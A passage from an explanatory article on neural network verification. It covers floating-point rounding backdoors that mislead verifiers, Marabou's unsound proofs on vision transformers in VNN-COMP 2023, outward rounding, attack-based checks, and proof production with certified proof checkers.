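The backdoor in the hardest version did not activate in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, which leaves that version open to objection. They reply that nobody can list every order of addition a complex system might use, so a verifier should allow for all of them. The objection does not apply to the number-format result, because both formats are in everyday use.

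These networks were sabotaged, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary networks are labelled wrongly. An ordinary network as run probably differs from its exact version only by small rounding errors, which could make the label wrong mainly when the minimum of h is close to 0. The risk is greater for anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the proof would still apply to the exact version of the network rather than the one that is run.

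### The vision transformers of 2023

Marabou's false proofs in the 2023 competition show how a solver can cause a verifier to give wrong results. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which had two small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 and 100 instances for each. The radius was 1/255 and the time limit was 100 seconds. The team kept only images that neither an attack nor a simple bound could settle.

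Marabou claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 79. Nobody refuted the claims, so Marabou received full marks.

According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, Marabou could label vision transformer instances safe where the developers expected counterexamples. Vision transformers contain softmax functions, which turn scores into proportions, and products of two varying quantities. Marabou computed bounds for these parts and then passed the problem to Gurobi, which could return "infeasible" on such instances. Marabou took this as a proof of safety because "infeasible" means that no input satisfies the constraints. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the issue after the competition.

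The published ranking still includes the 200 claims. Marabou came second with 594.1 points, 100 of them from this benchmark. Without those 100 points, it would have dropped to fourth, behind PyRAT and NeuralSAT.

A "safe" label can be correct even if its proof is invalid. α,β-CROWN's proofs support 79 of the 200 "safe" labels, and by 2026 α,β-CROWN could prove 123 instances on the benchmark. Marabou's 2023 answers provide no evidence about the others.

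### Rounding outward and its costs

In the example with three significant digits, outward rounding prevented the false "safe" label, but it also loosens bounds, which can leave safe instances undecided. With b = 0.648, the minimum of h is 0.003 and the instance is safe, yet the outward-rounded bound is 0.648 − 0.65 = −0.002. Both ReLUs are already fixed, so further ReLU splits cannot help, and the instance stays undecided unless the program uses more digits.

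Outward rounding also gives reliable bounds for only some ways of running the network. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds with outward rounding contain the exact output but may not contain the output of a computer that adds the same numbers in a different order. The bounds are reliable for a deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding, which requires the deployed system to keep that order fixed. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that developers state which implementations their guarantees cover.

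PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when the tool runs on a CPU. They say it uses a GPU for larger networks, but they do not claim soundness for GPU runs, so the guarantee is missing where the sums are longest. Szász and colleagues tested their backdoors on ten set-ups, but PyRAT was not one of them.

A precaution that takes less computation is to leave a margin, for instance by proving the property for a slightly larger ε or accepting a proof only if the bound exceeds a small positive threshold. This would have prevented many of the counterexamples near the edge, but Jia and Rinard warn that it gives no guarantee, because nobody has shown that the verifier's error is smaller than the margin.

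Exact solvers would remove the verifier's rounding errors, but they are slow. Every calculation that prepares the problem must also be exact, and the result applies only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that supports exact arithmetic. Another option is to restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, chosen so that rounding the result removes any numerical error. The verifier and the network then compute the same numbers, but researchers know less about training these restricted networks to be robust.

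### Checking a "safe" answer with an attack

An attack can expose a false proof in seconds if it uses the same software that will run the network. If the verifier has already run PGD, repeating it adds little. A better starting point for the attack is the input where the verifier found the lowest margin, as in the third step of Jia and Rinard's method.

A verifier's bounds can also be checked without a counterexample. According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the results with the bounds it has computed. Suppose a verifier computes the bound h ≥ 0.2 for the small network with b = 0.7. The label "safe" is correct, but a run at x = 0.85 gives h = 0.055, so the bound is wrong and the verifier has a fault that may produce false labels elsewhere. Like an attack, this check can find errors but cannot show that there are none. A second verifier is a stronger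 check if it does not share a library or solver with the first.

### Proofs that another program can check

A user can have the verifier produce a proof instead of trusting its answer. Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in 2022. Each proof is a tree that follows the search. Each split becomes a branching point, and each discarded case becomes a leaf with a list of multipliers. Multiplying the case's linear constraints by these numbers and adding them up gives an obvious contradiction. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

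For the small network with b = 0.7, one split on A is enough, and the two leaves are short.

- If A is off, h = 0.7 + 0.3x + 12B. Multiply x ≥ −1 by 0.3 and B ≥ 0 by 12. Adding the results gives h ≥ 0.4.
- If A is on, h = 4.9 − 5.7x + 12B. Multiply B ≥ 0 by 6.3 and B ≥ x − 0.85 by 5.7. The results add up to 12B ≥ 5.7x − 4.845, so h ≥ 0.055.

The query requires h ≤ 0, which contradicts the bounds in both leaves. A checker has to confirm that the two cases cover the region, that the network obeys each inequality, and that the sums are right, none of which requires search. The multipliers don't have to be exact. With 6.31 and 5.69 in the second leaf, the bound is 0.0635 − 0.01x, which is still at least 0.0535. The verifier can therefore find its multipliers in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, as long as the checker computes the sums accurately.

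Larger proofs also contain *lemmas*, which record how the verifier narrowed the range of a ReLU. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes each lemma as a known bound, a new bound that follows from it, and a vector that proves the step.

In tests on the aircraft networks, Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases, and doing so increased its running time by only 5.7 per cent on average, though these networks are small. Checking a proof was usually much faster than the original search. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) is less favourable about proof production. Proofs can take up a lot of memory, because their size depends on the number of splits, which may grow exponentially. The verifier also has to switch off optimisations that the proof format does not support, which slows the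 search.

Elboher and colleagues propose to prove the property on a smaller network rather than the original. Their method merges neurons with similar ranges and replaces them with an interval wide enough to cover everything the merged neurons could contribute. The certificate combines a proof that the smaller network is safe with a proof that its possible outputs include those of the original. To save time, the verifier first runs without producing proofs and generates them only after it has found the smaller network safe. They have not yet implemented or tested this design.

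### What a proof certifies

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a proof transfers the need for trust from the verifier to the checker. The checker is much simpler, but it can still have bugs, and the first one for Marabou's proofs was part of Marabou itself. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) moves the checker to Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) uses the prover to show that when the checker accepts the multipliers, the constraints have no solution. More reliable checking is again slower, so the 2023 version offers several checking modes.

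The checker confirms only that a proof holds for a list of equations and inequalities. The proof can be valid but concern the wrong instance if the verifier misread the network file, applied ε to rescaled pixels or received a query that someone forgot to negate. The proof also describes the network in exact arithmetic, so checking it would not detect the backdoors of Szász and colleagues.

Few verifiers produce such proofs, and Zhou and colleagues object that the technique depends on the particular verifier, so it is unsuitable for testing most others. The 2022 method of Isac and colleagues also covers only piecewise linear functions such as ReLU. This excludes softmax, so the method could not have certified Marabou's answers on the vision transformers a year later or shown them to be wrong.
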